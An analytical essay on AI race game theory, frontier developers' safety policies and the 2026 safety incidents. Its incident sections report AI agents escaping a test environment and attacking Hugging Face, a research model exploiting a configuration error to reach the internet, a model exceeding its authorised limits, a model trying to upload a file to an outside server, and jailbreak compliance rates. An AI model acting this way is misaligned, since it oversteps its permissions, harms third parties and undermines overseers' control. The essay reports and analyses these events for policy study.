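Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

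When μ is large, the teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins, but when μ is small, they are close enough that even a small cut can. The other important number is enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

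Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *e*, but only if the AI is safe, which has probability *s*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
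- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the loss is ε/*n*.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

if μ is less than *en*. If μ is equal to *en* or larger, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose two teams have μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1. If both were completely safe, a team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by two points, which would add 0.02 to its expected payoff. The extra risk would subtract only 0.005, because it affects the team's payoff only when that team wins, which is half the time. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until *s* reaches 0.25. At that point the gain from another one-point cut has also fallen to 0.005, because winning would probably lead to disaster. The chance of disaster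 is 75%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's recklessness harms it only if it wins. Each team wins a third as often in a race of six as in a race of two, but the temptation to cut safety is the same. Lower enmity between teams weakens that temptation. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects.

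The value of 0.5 for μ is arbitrary, so the percentages are not forecasts. If μ were 2, the two hostile teams in the first row would choose complete safety.

### How knowing more can raise the risk

That last result depends on the teams' ignorance. The next table keeps two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 and changes only what they know.

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Chance of disaster |
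|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

A team with no information assumes it is average. With μ = 2, cutting safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by only half a percentage point, too little to justify the extra danger.

A weak team that knows its own capability has little to lose by taking more risk, because it would probably lose a careful race. With *n* teams, each team's safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *x* is its own capability. Here that equals *x*/2. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages four-thirds, so its safety averages two-thirds and the chance of disaster is one-third.

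When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If it leads by 0.3, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 lower. At a safety level of 0.3, the leader can't be overtaken even by a team that takes no precautions, so the second team gives up. At any higher level, the second team could overtake the leader and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Two random capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time, so most leaders have too small a lead to choose full safety without risking being overtaken.

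Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can hinder trust, their main remedy for enmity.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the sum

In the model above, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) allows a disaster of any severity and concludes that the severity makes no difference to the race.

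He has two players, and one of them is about to deploy AGI. The value of AGI is *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. It is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each player suffers damage *D*, whoever deployed it. The loser's share of the value is *S*, which Tan thinks is close to zero. The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of leading:

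(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. The next table uses *V* = 100, *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0.

| Damage to each player | Leader gets | Follower gets | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | −25 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |

In the second row, leading is a terrible outcome but still 40 better than following. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where AGI is valuable enough to make each player want to beat the other, but not valuable enough to justify the risk. In the example, the region runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 70 when the damage is 50, and from 20 to 1,020 when the damage is 1,000. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows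 that if the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever there is any expected damage.

Nuclear deterrence is different, according to Tan, because a country that decides not to strike first normally survives. The damage from a nuclear war is therefore a reason only against attacking, and fear of it restrains both sides. Deciding not to deploy AGI does not protect a country from its rival's mistakes in the same way.

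The calculation changes if each player thinks it is the more careful one. For example, if a player believes that its own AGI has a 0.5 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.45, then with damage of 1,000, following is worth −550 and the advantage of leading grows from 40 to 90. In that case, the players who most fear a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

The subtraction is correct, but it compares only two outcomes, in which one player or the other deploys AGI now, with the same risk. If neither deployed it, both would get 0, which is far better than −460 or −500. Tan leaves this out because he is describing a race that has already started and assumes the rival will accelerate.

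He also assumes that holding back does not make the rival safer. Yet in his model AGI becomes safer with more research time, and a rival that no longer feared defeat might spend longer on research. If that raised its chance of a safe AGI even slightly, from 0.5 to 0.55, following would be worth −450 and leading would become the worse choice.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader risks the deposit, so it does not cancel out. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the leader as cautious as society would want, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that if *D* is the damage from global ruin. The second is to share the prize. With damage of 1,000 in the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49.5%, which would leave the two sides almost nothing to race for.

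### Why other models give hope

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development, so both can hold back. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half.

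The table gives one country's expected payoff when *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Holds back | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 2 more to the country than holding back, whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. The country bears that cost either way, so it cancels out, as it does for Tan. If the rival holds back, the country can avoid the cost by holding back too, so accelerating leaves it 1 better off when the cost is 1 and 1 worse off when the cost is 3.

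The game changes when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in the example. Below that value it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman expect. The prospect of a worse catastrophe can therefore keep a race from starting, but can't stop one that is under way.

Abraham and colleagues also spread the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each and smaller rewards until it does. Holding back can then be stable even when the cost is only 1, provided that it brings larger interim rewards than accelerating. If each country sticks to one strategy and the chance of AGI is 10% a round, the difference has to be just over 0.11 per round. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be more than 1. An agreement would therefore be hardest to sustain when AGI looked close. Holding back also might not bring larger interim rewards, since a company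 with a better model can usually charge more for it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. These dangers could also create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues go further, and describe conditions in which a country would hold back even if its rival raced. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. The winner keeps control for certain if it paused, and with a probability of 85% if it raced. Four other numbers matter:

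- Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, so *C* = 2 means that this would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less certain it is that the more capable state will win.

These numbers determine which of four situations the states are in. Under mutual pause, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. Under preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. Under trust, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Under subversion, the leader pauses and the weaker state races.

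For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following limits.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption if *C* is below | Mutual pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in a trust dilemma when *C* is between the two limits. Someone who thinks losing control would mean human extinction would probably put *C* well above 8.9. Someone who expects a costly accident, and thinks defeat by a rival would be almost as bad, might put it below 1.6.

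A state can have reason to pause alone in this model because only the winner's safety matters, and a state that pauses may still win. In the first row of the table, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning and reduces the risk that somebody loses control from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, the state will prefer that reduction to a much better chance of winning. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, one country's acceleration exposes both countries to the full harm no matter who wins, so restraint by only one of them achieves nothing.

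Subversion can occur even when one state has a long lead, so a long lead may not be enough to ensure safety. Suppose that the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader prefers to pause, even though it knows the weaker state will then race, because racing would put its own likely victory at risk. The weaker state races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

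This model may make a pause look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all danger and that one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence. That describes a slow and perfectly careful race more than a moratorium, which might last for decades or never lead to a safe system. Although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, in their formulas somebody always builds it.

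The models therefore disagree because they differ on what a state can achieve by holding back.

| Model | What happens to a state that holds back alone | Whether both can hold back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | It loses, and the danger is the same | No | None on the decision to race |
| Abraham and colleagues | It will probably lose, and the danger is the same | Yes | Makes shared restraint stable |
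| Roussel and colleagues | It may lose, but the danger is lower | Yes | Can make each state hold back alone |

Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy its system and nothing can dissuade it. The assumption describes late 2026 poorly, when no government has declared that it is building superintelligence and a decision to hold back could still influence what others do.

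### Restraint between companies that can watch each other

In September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published a model of one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the model, two companies each choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

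The companies can race, or they can "pace", which means improving exactly as fast as safety research. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the risk of disaster is lower than this, lasting restraint is impossible, because each company would do better by racing even if the other raced too. If a company knows that its rival will race, slowing down reduces its profit growth by (1 − *g*)α. When the risk is higher than this reduction, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium, because a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while.

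With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and between them the companies are in another trust dilemma. (If the risk increases as AI gets further ahead of safety research, a suitable average takes its place.) If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes restraint possible at much lower levels of risk, although it does not rule out a race.

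The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy makes racing more likely in this model, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. If each company hides its latest model for some time after building it, a company could race in secret and build a large lead before its rival noticed. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. The results differ because companies in the newer model can respond to what they see, so the fear of setting off a race deters them from racing, whereas teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can learn only how desperate they are.

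Real developers often change their plans, so the newer model is the better guide, and openness probably helps more than it hurts. Tan warns that reliable monitoring would reassure each side while AGI was far away, but a country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### What the models leave out

Several players shape a state's decisions. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders also play a game against the other party, with a presidential election every four years, which can reward policies that harm the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, but in their model each country decides how fast its companies go.

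The estimated risk depends on whether the players are states or companies. In the 2013 formula, two states with an enmity of 1 and μ = 0.5 have a 75% chance of disaster. With six companies and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 83%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. An agreement between two governments would reduce the danger only if each could control its own companies.

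The models also assume that safety work holds a team back. Armstrong and colleagues subtract each unit of safety from a team's score, but some safety work makes AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Safety researchers had helped to develop this training method. If such gains fully offset the penalty for half of all safety work, each unit of safety would lower a team's score by half a unit on average. The two hostile teams in the first example would then choose a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the gains offset the penalty for three-quarters of the work, the teams would choose complete safety.

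In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, checking the work becomes the scarce and valuable part, so companies that check well will have an advantage. But they also expect companies to profit from releasing systems they have not checked, because other people bear much of the harm. Customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions and makes few mistakes, but they may pay nothing for protection against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. That protection could be the most important kind in a race to superintelligence.

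Useful safety work can also speed up the race. Kapelko proposes a body that would help AI companies share resources, charge them a fee, and spend it on safety research. He shows that this could close the suicide region, but only if the research does not also make AI much more capable. If it does, the fund would help bring the danger forward.

Nobody has measured any of the important numbers in these models. Tan places the current US-China race in the suicide region of his chart, although he says that neither the damage nor the chance of safety can be observed in practice. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% chance of losing control on AI researchers' survey guesses about the likelihood of disaster. Gan uses calibrated values to divide the incentive to race into impatience, the harm a developer does to others, and the wish to win. This helps show which motive might matter most, but the calculation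 concerns a sudden acceleration in AI progress that nobody has yet observed.

Small changes in such numbers can reverse the advice. If two equal states put the harm from losing control at 5, they are in a trust dilemma when σ is 0.1, but each should pause even if the other does not when σ is 0.2. No government could tell which value is closer to the truth.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 signatories called for a six-month pause, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit that year. Both are good evidence that concern had spread, but in their model a state's choice depends on how its leaders weigh the danger against the prize, and Trump has called the danger "a hoax".

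Because so little has been measured, it makes sense to rely most on results that do not need exact numbers. In all four models that have a winner, a smaller gap between winning and losing makes racing less attractive. Armstrong and colleagues represent this gap as enmity, Abraham and colleagues as *A* − *B*, and Roussel and colleagues as *W*. Tan narrows it by raising the loser's share. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, milder rivalry can make restraint harder because it makes racing together more profitable. The offers to share AI's benefits that Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose could also narrow the gap, but only if China believed them while it could still choose whether to race.

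## How companies have treated safety under competition

The models represent a company's caution as a single number, but outsiders have to judge it from the company's written policies, its conduct and what its staff say. A policy shows what a company is willing to promise and which exceptions it wants, but a promise proves little until the company has to give something up to keep it. Conduct is harder to fake, though it seldom reveals a motive. Employees know more about motives, but their accounts may be biased, since those who talk to reporters are often unhappy with their employer and those who speak at press briefings rarely are.

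### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements such frameworks share.

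Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026) promises delays in only two situations, both involving a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
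- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless or secretive rival, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities behave in much the same way, because the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead.

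In the policy, the company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the pledge before ever having to pause under it.

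In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", safeguards too demanding for one company to achieve alone, and inconclusive tests of whether a model was dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. This is an example of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry that fast progress leaves too little time to study each generation of AI.

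On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be sure. Under the old policy, a model that crossed that threshold would have required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, as if the model might have crossed the old threshold.

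Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the old pledge had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from 2024 it could apply whenever a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave the company a reason to decide that its models were not dangerous, because admitting otherwise would have been expensive. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main worry is that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing as much about their risks.

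Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He wrote that with the old pledge it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. By his account, people believed Anthropic had promised more than it had. Williams and Freund say the company did not correct them.

The rewrite also turned a future requirement to protect models against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. Aschenbrenner's programme for beating China begins with this kind of security. Competition among American companies may therefore have made it easier for a foreign government to steal a future model.

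### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI still promises not to release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but in April 2025 it gave itself permission to change what counts as adequate. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", it wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Critics objected, as Fortune (2025) reported. The full clause, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is narrower than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

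1. It judges that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It announces the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 20%. The third condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 21%. How much it could actually weaken them depends on the first condition, which OpenAI judges for itself. If anyone can download the rival's model, criminals will probably use that one, and OpenAI could argue that weaker safeguards on its own model add little danger. The argument would fail if the rival's model were hard to obtain or much less capable.

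Two companies with OpenAI's clause could not push each other to lower their safety standards, because neither may go below the other's. A third company without the clause could push both to lower theirs. The clause is safer than Anthropic's policy in one respect, which matters in a trust dilemma, where fear alone can start a race. It applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay ends as soon as the company stops believing that it is well ahead.

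OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, so the clause may change. Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. The three companies that have led the field all make some of their caution depend on what their competitors do.

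### Staff accounts of shortened testing

In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to release GPT-4o before Google's annual conference that May, and had given safety staff nine days to test it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without the usual safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a report.

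The number of days spent testing a model is a poor measure of thoroughness, since software can now run in an hour tests that once took people a week. But some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, although his complaint reduced his influence at OpenAI somewhat. Until that month, OpenAI had also asked departing staff to agree not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters revealed it, but public complaints from before then probably understate those staff made privately.

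OpenAI disputes that releasing models quickly sacrifices safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that wide access lets society learn to cope with AI, much as seat belts and better roads made driving safer. This is a serious argument for releasing models that people can safely learn from, but it does not address accidents that happen before release, such as the one OpenAI had in the summer of 2026.

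### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted more than two days, according to California's attorney general (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

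OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. In the table, reinforcement learning means training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The August entries for OpenAI come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the September dates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Anthropic described its pause in a post on 31 August.

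| Company | When | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | No end date given at the time |
| OpenAI | From August | Many research jobs involving its Astra model or hacking | Until they met a stricter security standard |
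| Anthropic | Summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

Rendall and colleagues fear that a race to AGI would become a race to the bottom on safety. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its best models and said so publicly after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In the simplest version of a race to the bottom, a company would ignore or hide such problems as long as its rivals kept going. California was already investigating the company, but no regulator appears to have ordered the pause. Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at OpenAI, had said in August that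 work would stay on hold for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The pauses were short, however. The two at OpenAI with known lengths total 25 days, and the first covered only one kind of training. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained about a point a month on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, stopping for 25 days would set it back by less than a point. The leading American companies were within three points of each other in April, so OpenAI could stop for that long without much danger of falling out of the leading group. Its pauses don't show whether it would stop for the six months that Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary.

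Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI had expected to sell it within weeks. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Withholding it did not slow the company's whole programme for long. By 18 November, seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI had already rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at "Critical", the company's highest level, for hacking and at "High" for the ability to improve AI.

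A company also has selfish reasons to stop its agents attacking other businesses, since the victims can sue and customers may leave. The pauses are therefore good evidence that competition doesn't override every other concern when the harm is visible and easy to trace. They are weaker evidence of how a company would handle a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control, because the company would have no earlier incident to react to.

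The lasting changes may be a greater burden than the pauses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. If every job needs that much more, the same chips can do about a sixth less work. The monitors follow everything the company's most capable research models do, and OpenAI says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

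The 20% also gives some idea of how much OpenAI had been saving. KPBS reports that after the July attack the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. This admission is probably the strongest evidence that any leading developer has neglected safety, because it comes from the company itself.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses it of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem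 "identified by every major AI lab". If OpenAI did admit to that number of incidents, it is stronger evidence than the claim about culture, which is a prosecutor's interpretation. Two days later OpenAI published a detailed description of its new safeguards.

### Developers in China, France and Canada

Most of the public evidence about safety elsewhere concerns promises and laboratory tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. Cohere met the February 2025 deadline for publishing, but its framework deals mostly with risks to business customers, such as insecure code. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed separate commitments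 on safety teams, testing and openness, which set no conditions for stopping work.

Tests suggest that DeepSeek's early models had weak safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's testing body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but Cisco, an American networking company, had found something similar that January, when DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of Cisco's 50 harmful requests. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time let 96% through, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 let through 26%.

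Nationality does not seem to be the main difference in how companies treat safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, and Google DeepMind got C. The American companies xAI and Meta got D, as did the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, and Alibaba, also Chinese, got D−. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and it gives credit for publishing safety information, so the grades partly measure openness. They also predate the incidents of 2026. Still, if rivalry between countries explained how careful a company is, xAI and Meta would probably have scored higher than Z.ai and DeepSeek.

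In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and as better when combined with a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter.

Mistral and Cohere were not in the institute's comparison. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, reported that two Mistral models were many times more likely than leading American ones to give dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons. Enkrypt AI profits when such results alarm people, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. In October 2026 Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA. One test by a rival can't show whether this was a design choice, a fault or an agent misbehaving as OpenAI's had.

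OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, but Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers are not known to have done so. These other companies may have had fewer accidents because their models are less capable or they run fewer agents. They may also have noticed fewer accidents or not disclosed them. OpenAI looks worse partly because Hugging Face published an account of an incident and OpenAI then searched for more.

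### Rival companies or rival countries

Companies point to other companies when they explain why they have limited their safety promises. They are more likely to mention China when they want something from Washington, as OpenAI did over copyright and Zuckerberg did when he wrote of slowing "geopolitical rivals". The table lists the main cases, with a judgement about what would probably have happened without competition.

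| Case | Rival named | Without that rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Other developers | It could have afforded to keep the pledge, though its tests would still have been ambiguous |
| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Another developer | The clause would have had no purpose |
| Nine days to test GPT-4o | Google, according to reports | OpenAI would probably have released it later, after more tests |
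| Days to test OpenAI's models in 2025 | Other companies, according to staff | Longer tests, though automation would have saved some time |
| Weak monitoring before July 2026 | None | Unclear, since a company without rivals can also be careless |
| OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | None | Perhaps longer pauses |

So far, the pressure on safety has come mostly from commercial rivalry. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so most of this pressure would remain even if every Chinese developer disappeared. A single American company with Chinese competitors several months behind could test each model for much longer and still be first.

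National rivalry has had a less direct effect. Anthropic complained in February that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety had made little progress in Washington. Rules for all American companies would have removed much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, because its closest competitors would have had to take the same precautions. One of the main arguments against such rules is that the United States could lose to China.

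The company policies could also link competition between companies to competition between countries, because OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's promises refer to developers in any country. If a Chinese company published a model with few safeguards that OpenAI would rate as High or Critical, OpenAI could try to justify weakening its own safeguards. A Chinese laboratory that came close to replacing human researchers with AI could likewise end Anthropic's obligation to delay, even if every American competitor was being careful.

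## How governments have treated AI rules under competition

Anthropic's complaint that Washington had put competitiveness ahead of safety fits a broader theory in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments now see safety rules as a handicap in the AI race, so each loosens its own for fear of falling behind. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". If he is right, every country ends up with more dangerous AI and none gains a lasting lead.

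### Why a government might give up its rules

According to Abiri, giving up safety rules makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed can produce a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting to the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the new dangers of hurrying.

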